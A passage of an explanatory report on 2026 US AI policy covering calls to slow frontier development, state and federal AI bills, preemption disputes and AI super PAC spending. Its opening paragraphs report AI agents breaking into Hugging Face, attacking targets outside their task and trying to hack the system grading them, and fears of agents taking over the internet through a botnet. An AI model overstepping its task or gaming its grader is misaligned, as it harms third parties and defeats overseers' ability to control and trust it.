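Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers might soon be unable to understand or control the results. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, describing the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

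Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He described this as a personal worry, not a calculation. He also warned against treating the break-in as one company's failure, because less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

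He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense at the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently on their own, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn much more from models, and he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic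 governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want the slowdown to help China overtake the United States, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he combined it with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft.

Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and he told Fortune that he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much smaller concession, because withholding a finished model protects the public from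 misuse but still lets the company use it to build a stronger one. Withholding models also would not have prevented the break-in, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Like the Kill Switch Act, the idea of a slowdown predated Coxon's resignation, but it drew much more attention afterwards. In June, Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development, and in late July Altman had suggested that developers might need to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition for government help in pacing automated AI development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

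### How Republican leaders replied

Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, both answered that a slowdown would help China. On 13 September, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Johnson rejected a moratorium the same day and argued against an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI. He said the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed, and he preferred technology companies to take the lead on safety. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes both men.

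Their argument is strongest against a halt that binds only American companies. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which would tighten export controls to preserve an American lead while companies slowed down. The plan's success would depend on how large the lead is and how well the controls hold. Johnson preferred to let companies lead, but the heads of three leading companies had just agreed on the need to slow down, and one of them had asked for government help.

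The next day, Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. CBS News, in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), could not establish which rules he meant. Trump also claimed that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, probably referring to the export action against Anthropic's models. That action supports his claim that existing law can restrain a company. Lieu, however, had cited it to argue that the government had been forced to use an awkward tool because it lacked a suitable one.

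Vance and Sacks questioned the companies' motives. Vance accepted that AI had risks but found it "a little bit weird" that so many companies were begging the government to regulate them, and he compared their request to a Trojan horse. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted their altruism, because they would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

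Sacks was right that no law forces a laboratory to keep improving its models. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. The liability argument also works partly against Sacks. A company has reason to fear lawsuits over a serious cyberattack only if one is reasonably likely, so the warning could be selfishly motivated and still be true. If liability already encourages caution, though, Congress has less reason to add new rules.

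### Why Congress did not act before the election

The Senate was due to leave for the campaign at the end of September, and Congress had passed few significant laws all year. On 16 September, the Republican senator John Kennedy planned to seek approval for a kill switch that companies would control, using unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by 28 September the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

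Congress might not have passed a bill even with more time. The Speaker, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, had warned against hurrying, and the president, who can veto a bill, had dismissed the need for one. Supporters of legislation were also divided among several existing proposals. Lieu and Moran wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown, while Kennedy wanted to leave that power with companies. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, dealt with transparency, audits and incident reports, and involved a separate dispute over state laws. Kingdon's account helps to explain why all these bills gained attention after July but none passed, because there was a problem and there were proposals to address it, but no political opportunity.

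In November, Lieu still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress met in January. House Democrats, who had just won a majority, elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which gives him a say in the majority's agenda. In late November, his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### Anthropic proposes rules for the industry

In November, while these bills waited in Congress, Anthropic outlined legislation of its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal had five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

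The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was itself racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety. He considered its standards woefully inadequate, so he thought the example didn't justify the extra competition. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

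## The dispute over state AI laws and federal preemption

Several states had written their own rules for frontier models by the time Congress seriously considered any, so sponsors of broad federal bills had to decide what would happen to the state laws. The US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law, which allows federal law to override, or preempt, state law. Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and courts can strike down a state rule that directly conflicts with a federal one.

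### Floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress required large AI developers to hire an outside auditor once a year, while one state required an audit every six months. If the federal law were a floor, the state could keep its stricter rule, and developers there would need two audits a year. If it were a ceiling, the federal law would override the state rule, and developers would need only one. A state rule requiring an audit every two years would make little difference in either case, because developers would already need one every year.

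Congress could also bar states from requiring audits and not require any itself, which would leave developers with no duty to undergo audits. The first federal proposal, in 2025, took this approach.

### How SB 1047 became a national fight

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. A company that adapted a covered model would have duties similar to the original developer's if it spent more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10^25 further operations.

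Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Wiener softened it in August, partly to meet Anthropic's objections. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. Many opponents feared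 that it would discourage open-weight releases.

Most leading American developers are based in California, and the bill would have applied to any developer with customers there. A state legislature was about to set rules for models used across the country, so members of Congress took sides. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener agreed that Congress ought to act but doubted that it would.

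Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for high-risk decisions. Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, and Wiener used it to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

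### What survived in California and New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores sponsored the bill in the Assembly, and AI investors later spent heavily against his campaign for Congress. The original text would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's.

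| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All covered developers | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
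| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

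SB 53 kept SB 1047's duties to disclose but dropped the duties that could have stopped a release. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the largest fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

### Colorado's delayed law

Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law on discrimination, placed duties of disclosure, reporting and prevention on companies that build or use software for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, according to the Justice Department. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed it with reservations, saying the country needed a coherent federal approach instead. Legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so in 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

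Because the law covered so many industries, companies that would never train a frontier model had reason to oppose it. It also dealt with bias, which the Trump administration had begun to treat as a partisan subject.

### The case for one national rule

Technology companies that had fought state bills one at a time wanted Congress to settle the matter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association's economist expected from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

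The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group linked to a pro-industry super PAC, cited about 1,200 "distinct AI proposals and laws". Such totals overstate the burden on developers, since most bills fail and most that pass place no specific duties on developers.

Contradictions between laws are a stronger argument for preemption than the number of laws. In a debate on 1 December 2026, the association's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety rules that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers expected small businesses to suffer most and some services to withdraw from states where compliance was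 difficult. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. That would help with many conflicts, but not with those between two states' rules where federal law required neither.

Supporters of preemption also appeal to interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. People in Ohio use models that California regulates but cannot vote for its legislators. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Under that ruling, a state law is not invalid merely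 because most of its costs fall on producers elsewhere.

National security is the strongest ground for a federal rule on frontier models. An engineered epidemic would cross state borders, and state officials, like company testers, lack classified federal information about weapons. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepted in the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, but wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But that division would put SB 53 and Fiefia's own bill on frontier models under federal authority, so his position makes most sense if states may act until Congress does.

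### The case for state action

States have a general authority, known as the police power, to protect residents' health, safety and welfare, whereas Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution. States already use this power to regulate insurance, employment and fraud, all of which now involve AI. Congress has passed few AI laws, so if it limited state laws before setting a federal standard, residents would lose existing protections with only the promise of a replacement.

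Fiefia also called the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea from a 1932 opinion in which the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. A state's rule on how a company trains its models can affect the rest of the country, because the company will probably change the product for everybody. But New York's decision to copy California suggests that states can learn from one another and agree on common terms without federal help. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat, Monique Priestley, lead a task force of state legislators who try to coordinate their bills.

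Delay helps the states politically. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light technology regulation, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, since each new law gives more officials something to defend. For the same reason, Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

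### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed it. Senate budget rules require such bills to concern money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, made the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds.

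Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the preemption proposal, arguing that it took away powers that belonged to the states. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state legislators, attorneys general and consumer advocates among the opponents. The most important opponent was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which had a new law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she abandoned it a day later because she thought it still left children and artists exposed.

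On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The result overstates the opposition, because senators who wanted preemption gained nothing by voting for a measure that was certain to fail. Cruz, for example, voted to remove the moratorium even though he had proposed it.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

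That November, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of what he called fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence policy bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote against, but they failed in early December.

Once again, some of the opposition came from Republicans. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that she wanted a national floor but thought a moratorium on state regulation was a mistake. She argued that Tennessee's singers deserved the protection their state had given them, at least until AI could reliably detect a fake voice. Other Republicans warned of federal overreach, while Trump sided with the companies.

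### Executive Order 14365

Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge these laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose their "non-deployment" funding, the money for purposes other than building networks, from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Trump also told other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks promised that the administration would leave child safety laws alone.

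Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, answered that an executive order could not block states and that Florida would keep regulating AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also criticised the administration. Newsom accused the president of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

DeSantis had a sound legal point, because an executive order binds only federal agencies. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried the second approach in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a policy statement saying that federal law already overrides measures like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*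 (2026).

### What the courts have said

Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by late November 2026. Colorado's law, the only state law Trump named in the order, came closest to one. Musk's company xAI sued over it on 9 April, arguing that the law violated free speech by making developers change their models' answers to suit the state. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that the suit also raised interstate commerce, due process and equal protection claims.

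The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first court action against a state AI law. It objected in particular to an exception for software designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without ruling on the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that xAI, the department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general had jointly asked for the delay while legislators considered changes.

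Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It relies mainly on notices to the public, and AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that it drops compulsory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027. The administration got much of what it wanted without winning a case, but it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, since Polis had wanted to change the original law from the day he signed it.

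In a separate case that bears on the threat to funding, Indira Talwani, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the administration could set priorities before awarding grants but could not cancel grants already awarded merely because its priorities had changed (Larson, in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*). If other judges agree, agencies will find it easier to attach conditions about AI laws to new grants than to cancel existing ones.

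Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a computer industry trade group had asked him to veto it.

Pressure worked better in Utah, a Republican state. Fiefia's bill there would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but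 defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In it, the administration asked legislators to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. These aims were mostly popular and gave undecided members something to vote for besides preemption. EPIC called the outline "light on protection", while Schruers's association welcomed it.

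That month Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also require audits of high-risk systems for political bias, so Republicans who wanted more AI regulation did not necessarily want the same rules as Democrats.

### The Great American AI Act

The first serious offer to exchange federal safety rules for preemption came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit licensed outside auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum fine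 at $1 million per violation per day.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability would stand. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI-generated content. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules, so that a reluctant administration could not leave them unenforced.

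DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described the same bargain more critically, noting that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. The federal transparency and auditing duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan met resistance from progressives in her own party, and at least one safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the freeze, fearing that companies would use it to challenge a wide range of state laws in court. The legislators were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). On this question, a legislator's level of government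 seems to have mattered about as much as party.

### The FRONTIER Act

The draft was so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it up and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced the bill on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

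Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three groups of developers, with duties that accumulate:

- **Frontier developers:** Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers:** Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
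- **Very large frontier developers:** Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also give a licensed verification organisation continuous access to their records.

The bill's revenue threshold for large developers is far lower than SB 53's, so the bill would cover a company that spends billions on research but has sold little. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the bill would overlap awkwardly with Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act.

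Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contained the preemption clause, under which no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that placed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. A state could not, for example, have required audits every six months. Trahan's summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets, which suggests that the word "new" did not spare existing laws. States could still protect minors, apply general laws and regulate people who use AI. The clause was narrower than the June draft's freeze, but it had no expiry date.

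On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a revised summary of the bill, which would now override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The companies' main reason to support the bill had been to escape stricter state rules, which the new version would preserve.

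The summary also leaves open how to compare a state law with a federal floor. If a state required faster incident reports than Congress but exempted more companies, its law would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A judge might reach a different answer by comparing the laws as a whole than by comparing them one provision at a time.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. At that point, eleven bills made from the rest of the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. On 4 December, legislators still disagreed about whether federal rules should preempt state ones, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

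Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Meanwhile, California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress meets.

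## Campaign money for and against AI regulation

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future less than two months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. This network of super PACs supports candidates who want a single set of light national rules. People who wanted stricter rules formed their own super PACs. By the November 2026 election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

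### How a super PAC tries to change policy

A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mostly buys advertising. An industry can use one to help friendly candidates win, hoping they will remember its support. It can also spend heavily against one critic to warn other politicians, which may influence hundreds of legislators who are never attacked themselves.

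The advertisements often avoid discussing the industry that funds them. The reporter Matt Sledge told The Intercept (2026) that voters may tolerate crypto, AI or gambling, but few want to elect a candidate who champions them. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm presented Chris Gober, who went on to win the nomination, to primary voters as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, though it did mention Gober's support for investing in technology to "defeat China".

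Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, showed in 2024 how well an industry's campaign spending could work. It and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who led the banking committee and distrusted crypto. It backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said members of both parties were scared that AI companies would do the same.

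### The two camps

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz are also among Fairshake's biggest donors. Other donors to Leading the Future include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and Ron Conway, a prominent Democratic donor. The network has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big, so it can have allies in Congress whichever party wins.

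Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related non-profit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal protections. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026).

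Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, joined the pro-regulation side in June 2026 and campaigned against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, another new safety group, announced $4 million in spending in October.

The two main networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both support some guardrails, including protections for children, according to a CNBC article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They mainly disagree over whether a national law should override state laws.

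### Pledged, raised and spent

Reports of each network's size vary widely, partly because some count promises and others count money that has arrived or gone out.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $140 million in commitments | Goal of $50 million, as of February 2026 |
| Raised | About $75 million by June 2026 | Not fully public |
| Spent directly on primaries, from election filings | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
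| Total spent by the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, but that figure probably includes pledges. The newsletter Citation Needed lists $75.1 million in industry contributions to the group. Leading the Future received nothing in the third quarter and had just over $20 million left after the election. This implies that it spent about $55 million, which fits the total in the table. Direct spending on candidates is lower, perhaps because the total includes staff, other running costs and state campaigns.

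Public First's total is harder to check because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. The networks left most state politics to others, such as Meta, which announced $65 million for two super PACs that focus on state contests.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for an open House seat in Manhattan that was certain to stay Democratic. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June primary.

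Think Big's advertisements focused on immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, which has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Think Big's messages urged Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE." Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, who supported the Trump administration's border crackdown, was helping to pay for the attack.

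Three AI groups spent nearly $19 million on Bores's behalf, including about $15 million from Public First, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). His supporters so outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but he lost narrowly to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher won with 39% of the vote.

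The result did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry.

The attacks may not have decided the race either. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. The nearly $19 million spent in support of Bores must have helped too, so the backlash explains at most part of his rise.

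Molly White, who writes Citation Needed and tracks the industry's spending, told Michigan Public (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) that one junior member would hardly affect legislation, and that the super PACs opposing Bores mostly wanted to send other candidates a message. But a legislator who studied the race would have seen that sponsoring an AI law could attract $8 million in hostile advertising and more than twice as much in support.

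### The November results

The table lists the congressional races with the largest or most clearly opposed AI spending, as reported by White, Stan and other journalists. It includes some money spent in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| San Francisco, House | Public First: at least $3 million to a super PAC for Scott Wiener (D) | Won |
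| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R). Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost to a Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R). Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
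| California 34th | Leading the Future backed Jimmy Gomez (D). Guardrails Alliance opposed him and spent $300,000 for his challenger | Gomez lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
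| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls Alliance for a Better Future a conservative AI group. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on regulating AI.

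Leading the Future's most expensive defeat of the general election was in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Public First's best results were wins by two candidates who had written state AI laws. Wiener won the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his bill SB 1047. Rutinel had helped write Colorado's law on discrimination by AI.

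Still, party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. The Democrat won every contest between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever AI group had paid for advertisements. The Republicans backed by Public First lost in Alabama and Florida, while the Democrat backed by Leading the Future held his seat in Florida. Party does not explain the clearest exception, California's 34th district, where Gomez lost to a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance had opposed him, but his challenger also had her own appeal to voters.

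### Why Leading the Future lost donors

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew the offer in September 2026 after many OpenAI employees objected. Conway had been the group's only named Democratic funder. In October, his spokesman said Conway regretted giving money and would not do so again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

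*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) argues that the group courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves. Hashim and Irwin also think that Brockman and his colleagues underestimated their own staff's anger, and that the summer's incidents made it untenable to block state laws without a federal replacement. They have a stake in this account, since they credit their own publication with some of the backlash inside OpenAI. The order of events fits their account but does not separate the effects of the Bores campaign in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July.

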